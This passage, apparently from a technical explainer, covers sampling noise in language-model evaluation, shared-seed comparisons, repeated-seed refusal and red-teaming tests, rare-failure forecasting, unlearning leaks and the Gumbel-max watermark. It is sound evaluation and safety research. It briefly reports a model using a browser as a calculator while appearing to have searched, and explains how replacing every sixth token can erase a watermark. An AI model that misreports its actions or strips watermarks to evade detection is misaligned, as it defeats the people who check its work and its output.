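$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]}_{\text{prediction}}\Big).$$

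In the 30-question example, all of the variance is prediction noise. For the model that always gets the same 15 right, all of it is data noise, since a new set of 30 questions might contain 12 or 18 that it can answer. The standard error is 9.1 points in both cases. With $R$ independent answers per question, the prediction term shrinks to $\mathbb{E}_i[p_i(1-p_i)]/R$ and the data term does not change. Ten answers per question would reduce the first model's standard error to 2.9 points and leave the second's at 9.1.

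Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even infinitely many runs would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%. The team used a temperature of 0.3, and extra runs would probably narrow the intervals more at a higher temperature.

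Their data also show that an evaluator can easily get the error bar wrong by treating 495 results, from five runs on 99 problems, as independent trials. The resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting how the model would do on new problems, because repeated attempts at one problem give less information than attempts at different problems. It was about twice as wide as necessary for the model's average score on the same 99 problems, because differences in difficulty between those problems add no error to that average. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking.

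Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise and that averaging is well worth the extra runs. This is compatible with the previous result because Wang looks at differences between models. A hard question is normally hard for both models, so most of the data noise cancels when an evaluator compares them question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison is significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator pairs the results by problem and averages many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for finding out which of two models is better than for estimating how well one model would do on similar problems. Wang also found less prediction noise at low temperatures.

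Many evaluators estimate prediction noise by running the benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores. Computing the variance separately for each question and then averaging is much better. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. The per-question method works only if each question has its own random numbers.

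### What a greedy score leaves out

Greedy decoding removes prediction noise but also changes what the score measures. Suppose a model gives the right letter on a multiple-choice question with probability 0.4 and each of the three wrong letters with probability 0.2. Its sampled score averages 40%, while its greedy score is 100%. If one wrong letter had probability 0.45 instead, the greedy score would be zero. The greedy score is the share of such questions on which the model's most likely answer is right, so it doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly certain from one that is nearly undecided.

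Greedy decoding can score higher than sampling, lower, or about the same. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding did better than the average sampled answer on most of the benchmarks tested, but sampling did better on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower temperatures gave steadier but noticeably lower scores on their maths benchmarks. On a coding test in *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 models kept a program working through an average of 6.38 rounds of rewriting with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies. If users will get sampled answers, the sampled average is the relevant figure.

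Greedy runs can also make a score look more certain than it is. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports that three greedy runs of one model with different seeds varied by less than half a point. It adds that this variation can't be used to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same questions. Temperature 0 doesn't always make scores steady, either. Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much spread between runs at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They tested multi-step strategies with a commercial model, so small numerical differences on the provider's servers may have grown over many calls.

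### One seed for every question

If an evaluator gives every request the same seed, the answers to different questions are no longer independent. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model answered the set 100 times at temperature 1, with a new seed for each pass but the same seed for all the questions within a pass. When the sampling noise favoured answer B, it did so on every question the model was unsure about. The share of answers going to each letter varied 11.8 times as much between passes as it did after Ali shuffled each question's answers across the passes. When every answer had its own seed, the ratio was 1.03.

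The number of correct answers per pass didn't vary more than usual. A pass that favoured B gained on questions whose answer was B and lost on the others, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled. On a less balanced benchmark, they wouldn't. Suppose all 30 questions in the earlier example are yes-or-no questions whose right answer is "yes", and the model gives each answer with probability 0.5. If every question uses the same seed, the model answers "yes" 30 times or "no" 30 times. The score is 100% or 0%, and its standard deviation is 50 points instead of 9. A safety test in which the model judges whether each of a list of requests is harmful could easily have this form.

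Ali therefore advises giving each sampled answer its own seed, which the evaluator can record as before.

### Running two models on the same noise

Sharing random numbers between models can be useful, unlike sharing them between questions. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model on the 30-question benchmark. If each copy uses separate random numbers, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If both copies use the same random numbers on each question, they give the same answers and the difference is zero.

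Corvelo Benz and colleagues generalise this to models that are not identical. They write the token at position $i$ as

$$T_i=f(D_i,U_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the distribution that the model computes from the prompt and the tokens so far, $U_i$ is the noise, and $f$ is the sampler. Swapping one model for another changes $D_i$, while $f$ and all the $U_i$ stay fixed. The second response is then a counterfactual: what would have come out if another model had received the same luck. In practice, the evaluator runs both models with the same seed, which takes no extra time or memory. People who run simulations have long used the same trick under the name "common random numbers".

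Let $R_m(U)$ be 1 if model $m$ answers a given question correctly with noise $U$, and 0 if it doesn't. The expected difference $R_m-R_{m'}$ is the same whether the models share their noise or not, because each model's own distribution is unchanged. The variance of the difference does change:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U')]=\mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U)]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}[R_m(U),R_{m'}(U)].$$

The left side has independent noise $U$ and $U'$, and the right side has shared noise. The identity follows from the usual formula for the variance of a difference, since the covariance is zero when the noise is independent. The team also states the identity for randomly chosen questions. In that case, the covariance has to be taken within each question and then averaged over the questions, because two models that do worse on the same questions have correlated scores even with independent noise.

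Suppose one model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.5 and another does so with probability 0.6. With independent noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is $0.25+0.24=0.49$. With shared Gumbel noise, the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so both are right with probability 0.5. The covariance is then $0.5-0.5\times0.6=0.2$, and the variance falls to $0.49-0.4=0.09$. The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so shared noise reduces it by 82%.

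Sharing seeds helps only if the covariance is positive, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it is in two situations. In the first, there are two possible one-token answers, both models give each a nonzero probability, and the sampler has the stability property of Gumbel-max described earlier, that a winning token keeps winning if its probability grows by the largest factor. In the second, any number of one-token answers is possible, but the sampler must be Gumbel-max and the two models must be sufficiently similar. The proof shows that some degree of similarity is enough but doesn't establish how much. The team points out that an evaluator in the first situation could read off the two probabilities instead of sampling. Sharing seeds is most useful where that is impractical, and there its benefit has to be measured.

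### How many samples shared noise saves

The team tested six models on MMLU: Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three quantised copies of the 8B model, which store its weights with less precision. The models had to reply with a single letter. Each model answered every question ten times, with a different seed each time. In the coupled runs, all the models used the same ten seeds.

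The team compared the 1B and 3B models on the college computer science questions. It treated the score difference over 1,000 samples as the true difference, then drew smaller subsets to see how fast estimates with shared and independent noise approached it. Shared noise needed 40% fewer samples to get within about 0.034. For the most similar pairs of models, the reduction reached 75%. On HumanEval and the school maths problems of GSM8K, shared noise also reduced the number of samples needed for similar pairs, such as the 8B model and its 8-bit copy, but not for dissimilar pairs.

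The two similar models from the earlier example show why similarity matters so much. Their probabilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one model and 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16 in the other. They disagree 61% of the time with independent noise, almost entirely by luck, and 4.4% of the time with shared Gumbel noise. No method of pairing their answers could get below 4%, because that is how much probability has moved from C to A and B.

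In a long response, these small chances of disagreement add up from token to token. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, avoid this by pairing whole responses. Their sampler draws a response $X$ from a base model $p_0$ and copies it as the response of an updated model $p_j$ with probability

$$\min\{1,\;p_j(X)/p_0(X)\}.$$

If it doesn't copy $X$, it draws a new response from the texts that the update made more likely. Each model keeps its own distribution, and the two responses match as often as mathematically possible. When they match, their scores cancel in the comparison, so a judge doesn't have to score them. The team compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with three later versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. At the same precision, generation and judging together cost 46% to 51% less than with independent sampling. These savings come from both pairing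 the responses and skipping unnecessary scores, and the team calculated them from runs it had already completed.

### How shared noise can change a ranking

For average scores, shared noise leads to the same conclusion as independent noise but requires fewer samples. Many evaluations of open-ended answers instead show a judge two responses and ask which is better. A model's win-rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, which depends on how the evaluator pairs the responses.

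Suppose that each prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and that two models give the good one with probabilities $p<p'$. With independent noise, the weaker model wins with probability $p(1-p')$ and the stronger with probability $p'(1-p)$. With shared noise, the weaker model never wins and the stronger wins with probability $p'-p$. The stronger model's lead is $p'-p$ in both cases, because independent noise turns some ties into wins and raises both models' probabilities of winning by the same amount, $p(1-p')$.

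These extra wins can't change the order of two models, but they can change the order of three, because the number of extra wins can differ between pairs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts. In the table, each win-rate is an average over both prompts and both opponents, and the extra wins are the difference between the two win-rates.

| | Good answer, first prompt | Good answer, second prompt | Average | Win-rate, shared noise | Extra wins from luck | Win-rate, independent noise |
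|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.0525 | 0.10200 | 0.15450 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.0225 | 0.13425 | 0.15675 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.0300 | 0.13225 | 0.16225 |

Model 1 ranks first with shared noise and last with independent noise. These rankings come from exact probabilities, so more samples would not make them agree. Model 1 always gives the good answer to the second prompt, so neither it nor its opponents can win there by luck. Models 2 and 3 sometimes fail on that prompt and sometimes beat each other by luck.

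The team looked for the same effect in real models, using 500 questions that people had put to chatbots. The same six Llama models answered each question with ten seeds, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each pair of answers and could declare a tie. With independent noise, the 8B model had an average win-rate of 0.3863 and its 8-bit copy 0.3825, and the team's method ranked them joint first. With shared noise, the figures were 0.3670 and 0.3562, and only the 8B model came first. The other four models kept their places. The two models only narrowly shared first place with independent noise, because their 95% intervals overlapped by just 0.0002. Still, the gap between them almost tripled with shared noise, which also produced 24% more ties between them.

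### Which ranking to use

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent noise may not be real. In their example, ranking the models by win-rate with shared noise gives the same order as average accuracy, but this isn't always so. Suppose Model 1 gives the good answer with probability 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while Models 2 and 3 both have probability 0.6 on each. Model 1 has the lowest average accuracy, at 0.55 against 0.6. Yet its win-rate is the highest with shared noise, at 0.2 against 0.125, and the lowest with independent noise, at 0.22 against 0.255.

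Both reversals happen because a plain win-rate counts a tie as a loss. Counting a tie as half a win would rank the models by average accuracy in both examples, with either kind of noise. This remedy is exact only when answers are either good or bad. With three or more levels of quality, even a model's lead over its opponent can depend on how the evaluator pairs the responses.

The right method therefore depends on what the ranking is for. A user who will ask one model and take its answer needs to know the average quality of that model's answers, which win-rates measure only indirectly. Someone who wants to predict which of two chatbots people will prefer side by side needs independent noise, because real chatbots don't share their random numbers. A developer who wants to know whether compressing a model damaged it should use shared noise, which removes the disagreements that independent sampling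 would cause even between two copies of the original.

Shared noise also has practical limits. Each Gumbel noise value is assigned to a particular token, so the models need the same vocabulary. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to generate single characters, but the known conversions are approximate and might change the models' relative performance. An outsider can't apply the method to a commercial model without control over its sampler or access to its next-token probabilities. The ranking experiment used one set of prompts and one AI judge, whose preferences may differ from people's. Coupling makes the estimated difference between two models more precise but leaves each model's own score as uncertain as before, so an evaluator has to compute the error bar from the paired differences.

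One shared seed per question is not enough for a precise comparison. Suppose all 30 questions are like the one that two models get right with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, so the true difference is 10 points. The measured difference has a standard deviation of 5.5 points with one shared seed per question and 1.7 points with ten. With independent noise, the standard deviations are 12.8 and 4.0 points. A simple way to share several seeds is to compute each one from the question's number and the repetition's number, but not from the model's name. Each of a model's answers then has its own noise, which the other models share on the same question and repetition.

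## Refusal tests repeated under different seeds

An unlucky seed lowers a model's benchmark score by a few points, but in a safety test it can hide the harmful answer that evaluators are looking for. Developers search for harmful behaviour before releasing a model, a practice called red-teaming. In the simplest kind, they send the model a list of harmful requests and record whether it refuses them. Evaluators often try each request once, with one seed. If the model refuses, they learn that it can refuse, but not how often it would respond differently under other seeds.

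### The chance of catching a rare answer

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability $p$. One fresh draw misses it with probability $1-p$. Because the chances of independent events multiply, $n$ fresh draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of seeing it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ of a harmful answer is 1% per draw, 100 draws with different seeds produce at least one harmful answer 63% of the time, and 300 draws do so 95% of the time. Sending the prompt 300 times with the same seed leaves the chance at 1%.

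When the probability $p$ of a harmful answer is small, an evaluator needs about $3/p$ fresh draws for a 95% chance of seeing one, or about three million draws if $p$ is one in a million. If $n$ fresh draws produce no harmful answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident that $p$ is below roughly $3/n$, so 300 clean draws give an upper bound of about 1%. But 300 clean repeats of one seed provide no more evidence than one clean draw, which rules out only values of $p$ above 95% at the same confidence level.

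### More draws or more prompts

Trying new prompts does add coverage. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, one independent draw from each prompt produces at least one failure with probability

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the aggregate risk. For 100 prompts that each fail 1% of the time, it is 63%, the same as for 100 draws from one such prompt.

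The two approaches differ when some prompts are riskier than others. Suppose one prompt in 100 fails half the time and the rest never fail. An evaluator who picks a prompt at random and draws 100 answers to it has a 1% chance of finding a failure. Picking 100 prompts at random and drawing one answer to each gives a 39% chance. In general, if $P$ is the failure probability of a randomly picked prompt, then

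$$\mathbb{E}[(1-P)^n]\ge(1-\mathbb{E}[P])^n.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws from one prompt, and the right side is the chance of seeing none in one draw from each of $n$ different prompts. An evaluator who only wants to find at least one failure therefore does at least as well, on average, by using a new prompt for each draw. This assumes that the draws are independent. If every prompt uses the same seed, similar prompts tend to fail together, as Ali's multiple-choice experiment suggests, and testing a hundred of them may reveal little more than testing one.

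Measuring how failures are spread over the prompts requires repeated draws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on single harmful requests, measured without a system prompt or the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. The model could always fail on about one prompt in 19, or it could fail on every prompt 5.33% of the time. A test with one answer per prompt would give the same average in both cases, but someone who makes the same request ten times would get at least one harmful answer with probability 5% in the first case, averaged over requests, and 42% in the second.

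### Four models and 876 harmful requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals change from one draw to another. Larsen sent 876 plain harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds, 42 to 46, at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen says a prompt "flips" if its answers don't all get the same label.

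| Share of prompts that flipped across five seeds | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 4.9% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 9.9% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 13.9% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 11.3% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| Temperature 1 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Across all 20 answers per model, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average. Many of these flips were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share fell to 11.4%. The instability was concentrated in requests whose harm is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. This was true of 89% of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text and none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

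Larsen then asked how far an evaluator can trust a single test. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Larsen treated the most common label among a prompt's 20 answers as the correct one. One answer picked at random had that label for about 92.5% of prompts. The majority label of three answers was correct for 95% of prompts, and that of ten answers for 98%. When Larsen compared answers only with others at the same temperature, a single greedy answer matched the majority for 98.7% of prompts, and a single answer at temperature 1 did so for 90.3%.

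Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, which is enough to find out what a model usually does. But if a model fails to refuse a prompt 1% of the time, it still usually refuses, so a test that produces only refusals is correct by this standard. Three samples would reveal the failure 3% of the time. Even 20 refusals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

The failures Larsen found were mostly frequent. In 454 cases, a model fully complied with a request at least once, and in half of those it complied in about half of its answers or more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used 100 samples per prompt at each temperature. It is stricter than Larsen about sample size, concluding that three or fewer samples cannot establish reliability.

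### Flips at temperature 0 and errors by the judge

The 7.8% of flips at temperature 0 can't come from the seeds. One likely cause is rounding that varies with the batch, because Larsen ran vLLM without deterministic settings. Llama's five greedy answers were identical, character for character, on 73.4% of prompts, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also caused some flips. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were randomly sampled too. Larsen checked the labels on prompts where all five greedy answers were identical. The judge labeled these identical answers inconsistently on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone.

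The judge probably caused more flips than this check found, since the check covers less than a fifth of Qwen 2.5's prompts. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the others, it would have produced about 51 of the 81 flips. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of 45. Llama's greedy flips seem to come almost entirely from changes in the text, while most of Qwen 2.5's could be measurement errors. Larsen could not run the check for the other two models.

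At higher temperatures, the judge is less likely to be the main cause of the flips. The two judges labelled the same 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5 and agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of prompts that flipped across all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge error, because discarding disputed answers also discards genuinely borderline ones, and the two judges can make the same mistakes.

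Taking more samples makes a judge's mistakes more of a problem. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 draws will produce at least one false alarm on 63% of prompts that never fail (1 − 0.99^100). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 plain requests 100 times each at temperature 0.8. A crude judge that counted any answer without a common refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for all 50 requests. Manual inspection found one for about 42%. Any claim that a model failed at least once in n samples therefore needs either a judge whose false-alarm rate is well below 1/n or a person who reads the flagged answers.

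### What greedy tests miss

Many safety tests use greedy decoding because it is supposed to be repeatable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared it with sampling on five models, using 313 plain harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

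| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on 63% of requests. The results for Olmo suggest the judge was more accurate than that. If its errors were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's answers, and at that rate false alarms would explain only a small part of Llama 3.1 8B's 74%. But the judge may make more mistakes with some models than with others. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 also scored the same on the greedy test, although they differed by ten points under sampling.

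Testing with one answer per request can also make models look more different than they are. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) compared three models on the same requests, and their outcomes differed on 64% of them when each model gave one greedy answer. The study then drew five more answers per model at temperature 1, with recorded seeds, and shuffled them among the models. Single draws from the shuffled answers still differed on 54% of requests. Three identical models would therefore show about 85% as much disagreement by chance.

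Greedy tests have a similar weakness for checking unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information, such as private data. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had modified to forget the Harry Potter books. They counted an answer to a question about the books as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The model appeared to have forgotten everything under greedy decoding, but it still gave correct answers when they sampled from it.

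To express the risk as a number, the team counted the leaks $S$ in $n$ sampled answers and computed an upper bound on the probability that the next answer would leak. The bound is the value $p^*$ at which so few leaks would be just barely plausible:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p^*)\le S]=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, for example 5%. It exceeded 10% for 38% of the Harry Potter questions. An upper bound can be high merely because there are few samples, since no leaks at all in 20 answers still gives 14%. With 1,024 answers, the number in the team's detailed examples, no leaks would give 0.3%, and a bound above 10% would take dozens of actual leaks.

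The team also found unlearning methods that scored the same under greedy decoding but leaked very different amounts under sampling. Lowering the temperature made the amount leaked vary less, but it also made answers less varied on every subject. Scholten and colleagues instead trained the model to concentrate probability on a few answers to questions about the forgotten material and to keep its answers varied elsewhere. They also tested three models on harmful requests, comparing 1,024 sampled answers with one greedy answer for each model. In all three, the sampled answers were more toxic on average.

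### Estimating failures too rare to see

If a model answers a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once that day. Developers cannot test every prompt millions of times, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such risks from fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues sample from a second model $q$, a modified copy that gives harmful answers more readily, and then correct for the modification. If $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, their estimate from $k$ answers is

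$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to answer $x_i$. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws. Five hundred ordinary draws have only a 5% chance of including one. If the copy gives harmful answers half the time, 500 draws contain about 250 of them, and each counts for 1/5,000 on average, which brings the estimate back to one in 10,000. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, but the team's version requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

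Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one they tested. They first estimate each test prompt's failure probability, which takes either many draws or direct access to the model's token probabilities. A test with one seed per prompt wouldn't do, because it records only a success or a failure for each. The team then looks at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

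$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big)\approx \alpha+\beta\log n,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the team fits to the ten riskiest test prompts.

$-\log Q(n)$ therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-5}$. The exponent has gone from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6, so it should be about 4.17 for one prompt in 10,000 and 3.47 for one in 100,000. The riskiest prompt in a set of 100,000 should then fail about once in 3,000 draws, although no tested prompt had a failure probability close to that.

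The team tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, the "failure" was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability the team could compute without sampling. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming failure but too rough to give a precise rate. The method also depends on users sending the same kind of prompts as the evaluator, and the team notes that people trying to misuse a model adapt.

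Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took realistic prompts from past conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had an unreleased model write new replies at points in those conversations, counted the misbehaviour and compared their predictions with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They think this was mainly because the test software didn't reproduce the production system closely enough. They also acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million;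 by the coverage formula, the chance is about 10%.

### Would greedy deployment solve the problem?

A developer might reply that rare answers don't matter if users never receive them. If the deployed model uses greedy decoding, a greedy test measures what users will get. In the example with answers A, B and C, greedy deployment reduces the risk of the harmful answer, C, from one in five to zero. Larsen recommends low temperatures where safety is critical, and the toxicity results of Scholten and colleagues suggest that lower temperatures would have helped with the models they tested.

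The argument is correct for a fixed prompt and a batch-invariant server. But people phrase the same request in many ways, and each phrasing changes the model's output probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 0.19, and the same rewording raised Qwen 2.5's from 0.0002 to 0.45. These sampling probabilities don't directly show what greedy decoding would have produced, but a shift this large can easily make a harmful continuation the most likely one.

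If the greedy answer to a particular wording is harmful, everyone who uses that wording gets it, including people whom a sampled model would usually have refused. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but the outcome still depends on which wording a user happens to choose. If a fraction $q$ of wordings lead to harmful greedy answers, the probability that at least one of $n$ users with independently chosen wordings gets a harmful answer is $1-(1-q)^n$.

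Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured one such risk, that a model's answer will run on far too long or repeat itself endlessly. They used greedy decoding throughout and varied only the prompts. Their method estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of answers exceed some length, a tenth of those exceed a greater length, and a tenth of those reach the limit, the probability of reaching the limit is one in 1,000. They found such answers in all 12 models they tested, with as few as 200 prompts per estimate. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities can't be read as rates in ordinary use.

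A developer who deploys with greedy decoding should therefore test many wordings of each request, about $3/q$ for a 95% chance of finding a failure. If the deployed model samples, the evaluator can give each rewording its own recorded seed, so that the wording and the randomness vary together, and then draw more answers to any wording that did not get a clear refusal.

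## The Gumbel-max watermark, which gives one answer per prompt and key

An evaluator who wants more variety can switch to new seeds, but a company that watermarks its model's text can't do this as freely, because its detector must later reconstruct the random numbers from the text alone. Aaronson devised the Gumbel-max watermark at OpenAI and developed it with his colleague Jan Hendrik Kirchner. It preserves the probability of every token exactly, but a user who asks the same question again gets the same answer word for word.

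### How the watermark works

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a clear account of the scheme before presenting their own. At each step, the sampler takes the last few tokens, called the window $w$, and the secret key $K$. For every candidate token $v$ it computes a number between 0 and 1 with a pseudorandom function:

$$R_v=F_K(v,w).$$

The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

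$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the model's probability for that token. Raising a number below 1 to a high power makes it small, so an unlikely token wins only if its $R$ is close to 1.

If the answers A, B and C again have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their numbers are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.55, then the three powers are $0.30^{2}=0.09$, $0.80^{3.33}\approx0.48$ and $0.55^{5}\approx0.05$, so B wins. B also won with these numbers under Gumbel noise, because the two rules always pick the same answer. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) writes the rule a third way, as picking the largest $\log(R_v)/p_v$. It also gives the last five tokens as an example of a window.

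Taking logarithms twice turns the power into the noisy score of Gumbel-max sampling:

$$-\log\left(-\log R_v^{1/p_v}\right)=\log p_v+G_v.$$

The earlier proof therefore still applies, and each token $v$ is chosen with probability $p_v$ on average over keys. The key and the window together determine the token.

The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the model nor the prompt. For each of the $T$ tokens in the text, it recomputes the number $R_t$ that this token would have received, and adds up

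$$S=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln(1-R_t).$$

If the text comes from a person or another model, the $R_t$ are uniform random numbers, so each term averages 1 and the total is around $T$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt T$. In watermarked text the $R_t$ tend to be high, because a high number helps a token win. The term averages 1.5 when A wins, 1.92 when B wins and 2.28 when C wins, or 1.78 overall. A hundred such tokens therefore score about 178, while a hundred unwatermarked tokens score about 100. A threshold of 125 would wrongly flag about 1% of unwatermarked texts of this length.

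A token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its $R$ is, so it adds nothing to the signal. Sander and colleagues give a lower bound on the average score that rises with the text's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was. If only one token in ten is as uncertain as the choice among A, B and C and the rest are certain, the text needs about 1,000 tokens before its average score reaches the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

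### The same prompt and repeated phrases

If two users send the same prompt, the window, the key and the model's probabilities are the same, so the first token is too. Each later step then also starts from identical conditions, so the two responses are identical, barring rounding differences on the server. *GumbelSoft* (2024) points out that users may become frustrated when a model always recommends the same things. The repetition can also reveal to an outsider that the model has a watermark.

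Different prompts can also share random numbers. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker, which opens the model's turn. If this marker fills the window, the first token of every response uses the same numbers, much as in Ali's experiment with one seed for every question. The numbers differ only once the responses contain different words.

Within a response, a repeated phrase can start a loop. When a window recurs, every candidate gets the same $R$ as before, so the same token wins again unless the model's probabilities have changed enough. The next window then matches the earlier text too, and the next token also repeats. With fresh randomness and probabilities like those of A, B and C, a token would match its earlier counterpart 38% of the time, and five in a row would match less than 1% of the time. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi,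 Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) found this kind of bias clearly noticeable for prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies.

A longer window repeats less often, and Sander and colleagues consider repeats rare with windows of three or more tokens. But a longer window also makes the watermark easier to remove. With a window of five, replacing one token spoils its own score and the next five, so someone who replaces every sixth token can erase the signal. A sampler can also keep a list of the windows it has used in a response and switch to fresh randomness when one repeats. This prevents the loops but doesn't make a second response to the same prompt different.

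### Why no watermark survives a shared key undistorted

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, asked whether a better design could avoid the repetition. They use "key" to mean the secret key and the window together, and a key collision is a repeat of the same combination. They define three levels of "distortion-free" by how much text keeps its original probability on average over keys. Here $P$ is the model's distribution and $P_W$ is the watermarked one.

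| Their name | What keeps its probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise | One token $x$ | $\mathbb{E}_k[P_W(x\mid k)]=P(x)$ |
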